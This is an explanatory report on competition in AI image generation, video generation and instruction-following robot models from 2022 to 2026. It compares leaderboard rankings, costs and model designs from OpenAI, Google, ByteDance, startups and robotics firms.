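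OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, as the first DALL-E did. An illustration in the announcement suggested that a diffusion stage still turned the result into pixels, but OpenAI has not published the design, so how much each stage does is uncertain. In the first week, more than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures with the generator. A month later OpenAI offered the model to developers as GPT Image 1, and voters would have chosen it over the best startup's model about 64 percent of the time.

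Google responded in August 2025 with an image version of Gemini that became known as Nano Banana. The Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, which Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, linked to the image model. Nano Banana Pro followed on 20 November, and could render text cleanly within pictures and produce coherent infographics. OpenAI, by then on an internal "code red" over its rivals, released GPT Image 1.5 on 16 December.

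OpenAI and Google stayed close through the winter. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had 1,248 points on Arena and Google's Nano Banana Pro had 1,237, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). The best specialist model, FLUX.2 [max], had 1,169, so voters would have chosen GPT Image 1.5 over it 61 percent of the time.

### Planning before drawing

OpenAI released GPT Image 2 in April 2026. According to Toback's *A New Top Banana*, a post on a Duke University site, the model's "Thinking" mode uses a language model to plan the position and spacing of objects and the wording of any text before drawing starts. The post relies partly on OpenAI's documentation and partly on social media. BestHub's *GPT-Image-2 Dominates Image Generation* adds that the model can search the web, check its own output and draw QR codes that scan.

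Even with planning, the model was unreliable about facts. Toback's test picture included a walkway between buildings that other models almost always leave out, but it also showed a building that does not exist.

Arena (2026) gave GPT Image 2 a score of 1,512 at launch, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 and the largest gap in the leaderboard's history. At that gap, voters choose the leader four times out of five. BestHub lists the model's lead in most of Arena's categories, ranging from 197 points for art to 316 for rendering text. This is roughly what one would expect if planning were the reason for the lead, since planning helps more with a poster full of words than with a painting.

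Other evidence points to a smaller lead. Arena revised the score on 5 May to reflect votes from all its users (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026), so the launch figure came from a narrower group. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* had GPT Image 2 at 1,339 and Nano Banana 2 at 1,255. At that 84-point gap, voters would prefer OpenAI's picture 62 percent of the time, instead of 80 percent at Arena's launch gap. Artificial Analysis tested the model at a higher quality setting than Arena, so the setting cannot explain the smaller gap. Different prompts and voters are more likely causes. OpenAI was first on both boards, but the lead of about 240 points comes from one board in one month.

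By August several large companies had moved up behind OpenAI. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over the company's previous model. OpenAI then released GPT Images 2.5 in September, in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. They took the top two places at Artificial Analysis and were more than twice as fast as GPT Image 2 at the same price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026). Sunburst scored 24 points higher than GPT Image 2, a modest gain equivalent to winning 53 votes in 100.

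### Where the specialists stood in 2026

On 11 June HiDream, a Chinese startup that makes image and video models, had 1,265 points at Artificial Analysis, level with GPT Image 1.5 and behind only GPT Image 2. According to 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026), HiDream had replaced the separate text model, compressor and diffusion network of older systems with a single network that handles text, pixels and video together. This is broadly similar to what the general labs had done.

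By late September the HiDream model had fallen to 28th and trailed GPT Image 1.5 by 85 points, which means voters would have chosen it over GPT Image 1.5 only 38 percent of the time. Early scores are often too high, and the model had only about 4,000 votes in June, compared with more than 13,000 in September. But NVIDIA's Cosmos3, also new in June, lost almost as much ground to GPT Image 1.5, which suggests that something about the voting may have changed as well.

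In that September ranking, models from OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance, all large general developers, held the first 21 places. The highest-ranked specialist model, FLUX.2 [flex], was 22nd with 1,027 points, and Krea's best model had 1,026. Midjourney v7 Alpha, from April 2025, was 112th with 878. That somewhat understates Midjourney's standing, because the board listed no newer Midjourney model. Its models are also harder to test because it sells subscriptions instead of developer access.

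Specialists had also lost the lead among open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 1,035 points, ahead of the startup Ideogram's best open model at 1,011. The open version of FLUX.2 also depends on a general lab, the French company Mistral, for the language model that interprets prompts.

OpenAI was still in front at the end of November. On 4 November it announced a version that was 50 percent faster and said people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). On 29 November Arena (2026) ranked GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first in its art category with 1,422 points and GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst second with 1,418, too small a gap to matter. The next model had 1,391. IT之家 reported that ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's general image ranking in 11th place with 1,296 points, the best position of any Chinese model.

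Black Forest Labs competes mainly on speed and price. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) reports that the new model ranks 14 places above its predecessor and ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in independent rankings, but does not claim first place. The better of the model's two modes makes a picture in about three seconds for 3 cents, while GPT Image 2.5 at its highest setting cost 21 cents in September. A shop that needs 50,000 product pictures would pay $1,500 instead of about $10,500, so it might well accept slightly worse pictures.

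### Do professionals choose by task?

People who make images for a living often object to a single ranking because they pick a different tool for each job. The best evidence comes from Everypixel, which offers many of these models in its own app. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a blind test in August in which 13 production professionals made 863 choices between pairs of images across 48 commercial scenes. The images came from GPT Image 2, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2, FLUX.2 Klein and real photographers.

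GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall, but in direct comparisons the professionals found the real photograph more plausible 51.7 percent of the time, and the difference was not statistically clear. If the votes were split evenly among the six possible pairings of the four contenders, each pairing had only about 144. The margin of error for that many votes is about 8 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest real difference.

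Rebules concludes that no model is best at everything. It recommends GPT Image 2 for precise commercial pictures, Qwen Image 2 for editing, Nano Banana 2 for quick drafts, Grok Imagine for creative illustration, and the FLUX.2 models for exploring ideas and then finishing them. GPT Image 2 took 40 to 90 seconds per picture in an earlier Everypixel test, a drawback for someone who needs many rough versions quickly. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) also found that neither model won all four tests, and that one cost twice as much as the other.

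The objection is right about how professionals work, but it adds little to the case for specialists. Of the seven models that Rebules recommends, five come from general labs and two from Black Forest Labs, so a studio that chooses by task would still choose mostly among OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The blind test is also weak evidence of the best that startups can do, because its only specialist model was FLUX.2 Klein, a small, fast model that scores 86 points below FLUX.2 [flex] at Artificial Analysis, and Everypixel did not test Midjourney.

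## Video, 2022 to 2026

For its first two years, video followed the same pattern as images, with general labs demonstrating new capabilities without releasing them and other companies bringing them to market. General models took over the image rankings in 2025, but most of the leading video models up to the summer of 2026 were specialized, many of them Chinese. OpenAI left the field while its video model was still near the top.

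### What video adds to a picture

A video generator must do everything an image generator does and also keep the result consistent from frame to frame. A face must stay the same when the head turns, and a cup that leaves the shot must come back the same colour. Objects must also move plausibly, and if the clip has speech, lip movements must match the words.

Leading models still fail at this in obvious ways. 光锥智能's *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026), a hands-on test from the Chinese technology press, compared four Chinese models in November 2026. One prompt asked for a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls in which a blow at one end should move only the ball at the other. Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 came closest, while ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 moved the balls too slowly. In the clips from Vidu Q4 Preview and Alibaba's Wan 3.0, balls flew at random. When the testers uploaded pictures of props,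 Seedance lost a scooter and turned a horseshoe magnet into a round one. None of the four showed a fork winding spaghetti as the prompt described.

Video also needs far more computation than images. One second of 720p video at 24 frames a second contains about 66 million numbers, about 84 times as many as a Stable Diffusion image. Like image generators, video models compress the frames, then process the result as tokens, small units like the word fragments a language model processes. 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026) puts a 720p frame at nearly 1,000 tokens, about as many as a thousand-word English article.

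Most video models are now transformers, networks that compare tokens with one another. This helps with consistency, because a patch of someone's face in the first second can influence the same face in the fifth. If the network compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons is roughly

(1,000 × 24 × seconds)²

Doubling a clip's length from 5 to 10 seconds doubles its tokens from 120,000 to 240,000 and quadruples the comparisons between them, from about 14 billion to about 58 billion. Developers compress video across time as well as space, so real systems make fewer comparisons than these figures. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Activant Capital, notes that a weak compressor causes blur and flicker however good the rest of the model is.

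Most leading systems use diffusion and remove noise from the whole clip at once, which keeps short clips coherent. xAI's Grok Imagine instead predicts the video in sequence, as a language model predicts text. This reduces the compute needed for longer clips, but small errors carry forward and quality declines as the clip goes on.

### Meta and Google, 2022

Meta announced Make-A-Video in September 2022. It learned what things look like from captioned pictures and how they move from videos without captions, so Meta did not need a large set of captioned videos. Google's Imagen Video followed about a week later. It used a chain of seven diffusion models. The first made a tiny, jerky clip, and the others added frames and pixels to produce about five seconds of high-definition video.

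Neither Meta nor Google released its system. Google held back the model and code for much the same reasons it had given for its image generator in May 2022. Tsinghua University had published an open text-to-video model, CogVideo, earlier that year, but raters in Meta's own test preferred Make-A-Video. So a university arguably demonstrated text-to-video first, though the general labs produced the first convincing results.

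### Runway's public models, 2023

The startup Runway introduced Gen-1 in February 2023, which restyled a user's clip, for example by turning a phone video into claymation. Gen-2, which opened to the public in June, generated clips of a few seconds from a sentence or a picture.

CogVideo's files were already free to download when Runway released Gen-1, so Runway (2025) is not quite right to call Gen-1 "the first publicly available video generation model". Alibaba's research arm released another open model, ModelScope, in March 2023. A user made a notorious clip with it of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, in which his face merged with the pasta, and people have tested video models with spaghetti scenes ever since. Runway has the better claim to the first system of useful quality, because its customers could edit real footage with Gen-1 in a browser.

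### Sora's demonstration and Kling's release, 2024

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI showed clips from Sora that lasted up to a minute, when public tools could produce only a few seconds. Sora cut compressed video into blocks, each covering a small area of the picture for a short stretch of time, and a transformer removed the noise from all the blocks together. At first, OpenAI gave access only to safety testers and a group of artists. Paying ChatGPT users got a faster version on 9 December.

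Kuaishou opened Kling to the public on 6 June 2024, six months before OpenAI released Sora. Kuaishou first offered it inside its video-editing app to people in China who joined a waiting list, then made it available worldwide in July. Luma, an American startup, let anyone try its Dream Machine on 12 June, and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha followed within weeks. OpenAI's demonstration of Sora had already shown all three companies that the method worked. The first public model in Sora's class therefore came from a platform company, and the first that anyone could use without an invitation came from a startup.

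### Sound and the rankings of 2025

Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated dialogue, sound effects and background noise together with the video. It was the first such system the public could buy, and it let users make a character speak without a separate dubbing tool.

Developers have since tied sound and picture more closely. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance moved from generating the two in parallel to generating them jointly in one system. Speech remains the weakest part. Many sounds look almost the same on the lips, and according to Activant Capital, standard measures of lip-syncing reward faces that barely move. Still, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes built-in sound and clips of 15 to 30 seconds as baseline expectations by November 2026.

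Google did not have a clear lead after releasing Veo 3. In August 2025, The Information counted 14 models from Chinese companies among the top 20 on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video list. ByteDance was first and third, Google second, fourth and sixth, and Kling fifth and seventh. OpenAI's original Sora was tenth. The startups trailed, with Runway's Gen-3 Alpha 22nd and Luma's Ray 1 24th.

Runway then rose from the back to first place. On 1 December 2025 it announced that Gen-4.5 led Artificial Analysis' text-to-video list with 1,247 points, ahead of Google and OpenAI. This was a true independent lead for a startup, but it was brief and limited to one board. Grok Imagine took first place on that list about two months later. On 10 December, Google held first and second place on LMArena's *Image-to-Video Arena* (2025), where models animate a user-supplied picture, with 1,403 and 1,394 points.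 Alibaba was third with 1,343. By May 2026 Runway's best entry on Arena's text-to-video board was 18th with 1,235 points, and voters would have preferred the leading model, ByteDance's, over Runway's about 78 percent of the time.

American general labs led Arena's video leaderboards through the winter. Google held the first four places on LMArena's text-to-video leaderboard on 12 January 2026, and on 27 January Google and OpenAI were tied at 1,370. On the image-to-video leaderboard of 6 March, xAI and Google were effectively tied, at 1,404 and 1,402 (Arena, 2026).

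### The closing of Sora

OpenAI relaunched Sora on 30 September 2025 with a new model, Sora 2, which added sound, and a phone app built around a feed of users' clips. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would shut Sora down. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled developer access to end on 24 September.

A company spokesperson gave growing demand for computing power as the reason and said the Sora research team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* relays reports that OpenAI had moved its computing power to coding and business products, and that Sora's daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000.

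Published estimates of the running cost differ by a factor of 15. Activant Capital repeats a figure of $15 million a day, and the DeepLearning.AI article gives about $1 million. A calculation by analysts at Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, helps in choosing between them. They estimated that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of chip time in total, spread over four chips that rent for almost $2 an hour each:

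(40 / 60) hours × $2 ≈ $1.30 per clip

At $1.30 a clip, $15 million a day pays for about 11.5 million clips, or more than eleven for each of a million users. That is just possible in the excitement of a launch, when clips were free. A cost of $1 million a day pays for about 770,000 clips, or one or two for each of the 500,000 remaining users, which is much more likely. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate for the months before the closure. The $1.30 may also be too high, because OpenAI charged developers $6 a minute for Sora 2, or $1 for ten seconds, according to Artificial Analysis.

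Estimates of revenue also differ, probably because one counts sales before the app stores' cut and the other counts them after it. The app-tracking firm Appfigures put in-app purchases at about $2.1 million, while Activant Capital gives $1.4 million in net in-app revenue over the app's whole life. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of such purchases, which would leave $1.47 million of the Appfigures total. Neither estimate includes what developers paid or any share of ChatGPT subscriptions, which came with Sora access, and OpenAI has published no figure of its own. On either estimate, in-app purchases would have covered only a day or two of running costs. ChatGPT took in $1.9 billion through the app stores over the same period.

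Poor quality does not explain the decision. On 6 March, less than three weeks before the announcement, LMArena ranked three Google entries first to third in text-to-video, with 1,381, 1,378 and 1,371 points, and OpenAI fourth with 1,367. The margins of error were wide enough that any of the four could have been first. CodeSOTA (2026) identifies the best entries as versions of Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. OpenAI also had a partner in Disney, which had agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters for Sora as part of a $1 billion deal.

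A general lab can thus give up a joint lead in video because it has better uses for the same chips, an option that a company making only video doesn't have. A company that owns a video app has reasons to keep going at a loss. Activant Capital argues that Kuaishou can subsidise Kling from its main business, where advertisers use Kling to make cheaper adverts and then spend more on the platform.

### Seedance, HappyHorse and the Chinese lead

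ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. That spring, while OpenAI was withdrawing, ByteDance added the model to CapCut, a video editor with a reported 736 million monthly users on phones. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references. It makes 4 to 15 seconds of video with sound and can include several camera shots in one pass, which helps keep characters the same across cuts.

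Seedance's closest rival was Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, which appeared in April. Seedance led Arena's early scores in text-to-video, 1,460 to 1,444, and in image-to-video, 1,454 to 1,444. HappyHorse led three of the four categories on Artificial Analysis, and Seedance led the other, image-to-video with sound, 1,182 to 1,168. By June they had tied on text-to-video with sound.

The size of the Chinese lead varied by leaderboard. In June, seven of the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis list for text-to-video with sound were Chinese, including four versions of Kling 3.0. LMArena's text-to-video board of 12 May had three Chinese models in the top ten. Much of the difference came from Kling, whose best entry on LMArena ranked 19th, probably because LMArena had tested only older versions.

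Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) offers three reasons for China's strength in video:

- Short-video companies have enormous amounts of footage and viewing data. Kuaishou averaged 409 million daily users in the second quarter of 2025, and they spent more than two hours a day on the app.
- Chinese firms release products fast, collect data on how people use them and retrain.
- American labs put their money and prestige into language and coding.

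The third reason fits Sora's closing well. The first explains Kling and Seedance, but it cannot be a requirement, because Alibaba is mainly a shopping and cloud company. Footage isn't enough either, since Google owns YouTube and still lost its lead on Arena that spring. According to the essay, lax copyright enforcement in China probably doesn't explain the gap, partly because OpenAI has its own history of misusing copyrighted work.

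Seedance has still run into copyright trouble. Soon after the Chinese launch, a generated clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt led six Hollywood studios to demand that ByteDance stop training on their material. In CapCut, ByteDance blocked uploaded pictures of real faces and copyrighted characters. It was unclear whether the same limits applied when people used the model through other companies that resold it.

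On 31 July ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds, and MiniMax published H3, a video model with open weights. By early September H3 was eighth on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard with 1,462 points, 53 behind the leader. That gap means voters would have preferred H3 to the leader about 42 times in 100.

### Gemini Omni

By then Google led Arena again, this time with Gemini Omni, a different kind of model from Veo. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists Veo under "Specialized models", next to Lyria, but puts Gemini Omni with the main Gemini models. Google describes Gemini Omni as combining Gemini's ability to reason with the ability to create, "starting with video".

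In early September Google had the top two places on Arena's text-to-video board, with 1,515 and 1,511 points. These were almost certainly Omni models, because Google's older entries were all at 1,364 or below. Wan 3.0, which IT之家 reported had just entered the ranking, was third with 1,494. Black Forest Labs, the image startup, was fourth with the same score, and xAI, now listed as SpaceXAI, had 1,491. Any of the five could have ranked first, so this was a five-way tie that included one startup. HappyHorse, second in May, had dropped to tenth, and voters would have chosen Google's leading model over it 62 percent of the time. Runway's best model was 27th.

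Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. 光锥智能 reports that it reached first place on both of Arena's video leaderboards, text-to-video and image-to-video, the same day. The following week, IT之家 listed Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh place and Wan 3.0 in eighth.

*Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30 percent price cut. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) adds that users can edit a video over several turns of conversation. General models brought the same advantage to images a year and a half earlier, and its arrival in video is the clearest sign that they are absorbing video generation.

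### MAGI-2, a startup at the top

On 24 November 2026 Sand.ai, a Beijing startup that makes only video models, released MAGI-2. 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) puts it first on Artificial Analysis' image-to-video list, above Seedance 2.5. Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026) reports a tie for first, at 1,163 points. A tie is the safer reading because the model had a day's worth of votes.

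Sand.ai addressed the computing problem with a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many small sub-networks. MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters but uses about 28 billion for any one token, which gives it a large capacity with much less computation. In *MAGI-2* (2026), the company reports that the model's average score over Artificial Analysis' four video categories rose from 998.5 for a smaller August preview to 1,150.3. That gap corresponds to winning about 71 percent of votes against the preview.

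Sand.ai charges 0.5 yuan (about 7 US cents) per second of 1080p video, roughly a tenth of ByteDance's price for Seedance 2.5. It has also promised to release the model files, as it did with the preview, which would make a top-ranked video model free to download.

People who tried MAGI-2 were a little less impressed than the voters. The Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 expected to laugh at it, but judged it about as good as a hypothetical "Seedance 2.3", better than version 2.0 and worse than 2.5 (*AI视频模型也终于迎来了斩杀线，它的名字，叫MAGI-2*, 2026). Sand.ai admits to faults in very fast motion, some cartoon movement and complex sound, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).

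量子位 also describes MAGI-2 solving a sudoku, an unexpected ability for a video model. Given a picture of a 9-by-9 puzzle and an instruction to solve it, the model produced a video in which the right numbers appeared one by one, with no language model working out the answer beforehand. This was Sand.ai's own demonstration, so it is little evidence of how often the model succeeds. Later training to make the pictures more attractive made such reasoning harder to bring out.

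### Sorting the leaders

The table lists who was first on each board at the dates covered above.

| Date | Board and category | First place | Kind of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video | ByteDance | General lab |
| 1 December 2025 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video | Runway, 1,247 | Startup |
| 10 December 2025 | Arena, image-to-video | Google, 1,403 | General lab |
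| 27 January 2026 | Arena, text-to-video | Google and OpenAI, 1,370 | General labs |
| 6 March 2026 | Arena, image-to-video | xAI, 1,404, tied with Google | General labs |
| 12 May 2026 | Arena, text-to-video | ByteDance, 1,457 | General lab |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | ByteDance and Alibaba, 1,211 | General labs |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video without sound | Alibaba, 1,357 | General lab |
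| Early September 2026 | Arena, text-to-video | Google, 1,515, in a five-way tie | General labs and one startup |
| 5 November 2026 | Arena, both video boards | Google | General lab |
| Late November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video | Sand.ai, 1,163, tied | Startup |

General labs led or shared the lead in nine of the eleven rows. If ByteDance counts as a platform company because it owns TikTok, that number falls to seven, and platform companies led two rows alone and shared the lead in another.

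Reclassifying Kuaishou as a specialist would not change the table, because Kling was not first on any of these dates. Kling may have led between them, and Kuaishou reported first-place rankings for Kling 2.5 Turbo at Artificial Analysis in the autumn of 2025. The change matters more for the public-release milestones, because specialists would then have been first in both 2023, with Runway, and 2024, with Kling.

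The argument for moving ByteDance out of the general labs also applies to Google, which owns YouTube. If both moved, general labs would lead outright only in June's silent category, and would share the lead in four other rows. The models are easier to classify than the companies. Among the leaders in the table, only Google's models from September and November belonged to a general line.

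## Robots that follow instructions, 2022 to 2026

In 2023 Google showed that a general model could control a robot from ordinary written instructions. Startups have competed with Google since then, and several of their founders had worked on that research. Nobody can confidently name the leader in late 2026 because robotics has no test that covers every main competitor. In the other five fields, an arena or a blind contest ranks most of the main competitors.

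### OpenAI's robot hand

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network moved the fingers. OpenAI trained the network entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The simulator kept changing the cube's size, weight and friction, so that a real cube would be one more variation. The hand succeeded about 60 percent of the time when the solution took 15 turns, and 20 percent of the time on the hardest scrambles, which take 26.

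After all that practice, the network could handle only one cube. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company could progress faster in fields with plenty of data. Language models could learn from internet text, but no comparable collection of robot movement data existed.

### Google's RT-1

Google began by collecting its own data. Over 17 months, people steered 13 robots through about 130,000 demonstrations in mock office kitchens, picking up cans, opening drawers and moving snacks. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) used these to train RT-1, a fairly small network of 35 million parameters. It took in the six latest camera images and a written instruction, and sent the robot a movement command three times a second.

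The team ran more than 3,000 trials on real robots. RT-1 carried out 97 percent of the instructions it had trained on and 76 percent of 21 new ones. Gato, an earlier DeepMind design that the team retrained on the same data, carried out 52 percent of the new ones. The new instructions combined actions and objects the robot had practised separately. For example, it might have practised picking up other things and moving apples, but never picking up an apple. In an unfamiliar kitchen or at an unfamiliar countertop, RT-1's success rate fell to 59 percent.

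RT-1 could also learn from simulations and from another type of robot. Adding simulated demonstrations raised its success rate with objects it had seen only in simulation from 23 to 87 percent. Adding recordings from a different make of robot arm raised its success rate at picking objects out of a bin from 22 to 39 percent. Later developers relied heavily on both kinds of data.

### How a vision-language-action model works

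RT-2, from July 2023, was the first model to go by the name vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google started with a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, and trained it to answer with movements. One cycle goes like this:

1. The robot's camera takes a picture. Software sends it to the model and asks what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, such as moving a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift.
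2. The model replies with eight numbers, for example 1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217.
3. The first number tells the robot whether to continue or stop. The next three set how far the gripper moves along each axis, the following three how far it rotates, and the last how wide it opens.
4. The arm moves a few centimetres, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, estimates that one task can take dozens of cycles.

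Google divided the range of each movement into 256 equal steps, and each number stands for one step. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one command, each step is about 0.08 centimetres. A value of 128, the middle of the scale, means no movement, 91 means about 3 centimetres in one direction, and 241 means about 9 centimetres in the other. The model handles these numbers exactly as it handles words, so Google did not have to add new parts to it.

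In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) also kept training the model on web pictures and text alongside the robot demonstrations, so that it would not forget what it already knew. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks, where both succeeded a little over 90 percent of the time. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 averaged 62 percent and RT-1 averaged 32 percent. RT-1 had scored 76 percent in 2022, but that test used new combinations of familiar things, while this one used unfamiliar things. On instructions that required general knowledge, such as recognising a celebrity or adding two numbers, the best version of RT-2 scored 60 percent and RT-1 scored 17 percent.

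Another experiment showed that the gain came from the web data. A 5-billion-parameter network trained only on robot data succeeded in 9 percent of the unfamiliar cases, while the same network succeeded in 42 percent when it started as a trained vision-language model. The robot data alone was far too small to train a network of that size.

RT-2 did not learn any new motions from the web. It could match a name to a face that did not appear in its kitchen demonstrations, but it could not fold a towel, wipe a surface with one or reliably grasp an object by its handle, because the demonstrations contained nothing similar. It was also slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and sent one to three commands a second.

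Google had therefore given the first demonstration, using a general model. But it did not release RT-2, and the RT-2 team noted that few vision-language models were available for others to build on. In June 2024, a group led by Stanford researchers released OpenVLA, a model of the same kind with open weights and a language component from Meta. In the group's own tests, OpenVLA outperformed a later version of RT-2 that had seven times as many parameters. A university was thus the first to let outsiders run a capable vision-language-action model.

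### Physical Intelligence

According to Lee, five roboticists left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence, a startup in San Francisco. One of them, Karol Hausman, had worked on RT-2 and became chief executive. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the company's report on a recent model, shares eight authors with the RT-2 paper. Pete Florence, another RT-2 author, co-founded the startup Generalist.

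Physical Intelligence announced its first model in October 2024. The company's paper, *π0* (2024), describes a system that, like RT-2, starts from a vision-language model. The startup used PaliGemma, which Google, a general lab, had released with open weights that spring. It then trained the model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, mostly its own, covering 68 tasks and seven kinds of robot.

The main difference from RT-2 is in the output. Choosing one number at a time is too slow and too coarse for folding laundry, so π0 has an extra network, the "action expert", that produces a whole second of smooth movement at once. It uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind most image generators. In training, the software mixes a correct movement A with random noise ε:

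Aₜ = t · A + (1 − t) · ε

The number t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise ε to the movement A, which is A − ε. To move a robot, the software starts with noise and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps. If a joint should turn by 0.8 and the noise starts it at −0.2, the correct direction is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 take it to 0.8. This produces up to 50 commands a second, compared with RT-2's one to five.

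π0 folded laundry, cleared tables and assembled boxes, which were beyond RT-2. Its successor, π0.5 (April 2025), aimed at unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence added about 400 hours of recordings from roughly 100 homes, and the robot then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in its training data. In November 2025 came π*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts and from people correcting it. The company reported that this more than doubled the amount of work it got through on its hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

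Physical Intelligence says its π0.7 model (April 2026) transferred a skill from one robot to another. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding practice had been on smaller hobby-grade arms. It had previously used the industrial arms only for other jobs. If the result holds up widely, a developer would not need new demonstrations of every task on every machine.

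Physical Intelligence has also been more open than Google. It published the files for π0 in February 2025 and later those for π0.5. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, dated 13 October 2026, it announced a test, with a waiting list, that opens its newest models to outside developers. Developers upload recordings from their own robots and adapt a model on the company's computers. The adapted model then sends commands to their robots over the internet.

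### Figure, Generalist, Skild and Dyna

Figure builds humanoid robots and the models that run them. In February 2025 it ended a partnership with OpenAI, and later that month it announced Helix, which splits the work between two networks. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, built on an open one, interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network of 80 million parameters turns its output into movements of the arms, hands and fingers 200 times a second. Both run on computers inside the robot. Figure trained Helix on only about 500 hours of demonstrations.

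Figure has published some of the more concrete results in the field. Between February and June 2025, it increased the demonstrations for a parcel-sorting task from 10 hours to 60. The time per parcel fell from about 5 seconds to 4.05, and the share of parcels the robot placed with the barcode facing the scanner rose from about 70 to 95 percent. The company made these measurements itself, and they cover only one task. In January 2026, the next version of its model, Helix 02, added control of the legs, and a robot using it emptied and refilled a dishwasher in a single four-minute run.

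Generalist relied on a large quantity of data. It trained its November 2025 model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Its main finding was a scaling law: the model's errors at predicting movements shrank at a regular rate as the data grew. Lower prediction error usually helps a robot, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish a task.

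Two Carnegie Mellon University professors founded Skild in 2023. The company trains mostly on simulation and videos of people, and has not published its total hours of real robot data. One of its systems learned to walk in simulation with 100,000 different robot bodies. Skild's videos show it adapting when a leg jams or a limb is missing, but they don't show how often the robots fail.

Dyna Robotics (2026) went furthest in using human video. In August it announced that it had trained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person footage, about 170 years of waking life, and that it too had found a scaling law.

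| Model | Date | Hours of training data | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | About 10,000 | People steering robots |
| Helix | February 2025 | About 500 | People steering robots |
| GR00T N1 (NVIDIA) | March 2025 | About 6,500 simulated, 88 from NVIDIA's own robots | Simulation and people steering robots, plus public datasets |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | People handling objects |
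| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | Over 1,000,000 | First-person video of people |

The largest total is 2,000 times the smallest, but the hours are not equivalent. When a person steers a robot, the recording includes the exact commands that produced each movement. A video of someone chopping onions contains no robot commands, so the model has to infer them. One hour of steering is therefore worth many hours of video, though nobody has established how many.

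### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics in March of that year. The model added physical movement to the text and image outputs of Gemini 2.0, the company's main general model. Google trained it on thousands of hours of demonstrations gathered over a year with two-armed robots. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 1.5, which could reason in words before it moved.

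Gemini Robotics 2 appeared on 30 July 2026. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for tasks at a table. In the new version's main demonstration, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in the green bin at the bottom. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a smaller version can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples.

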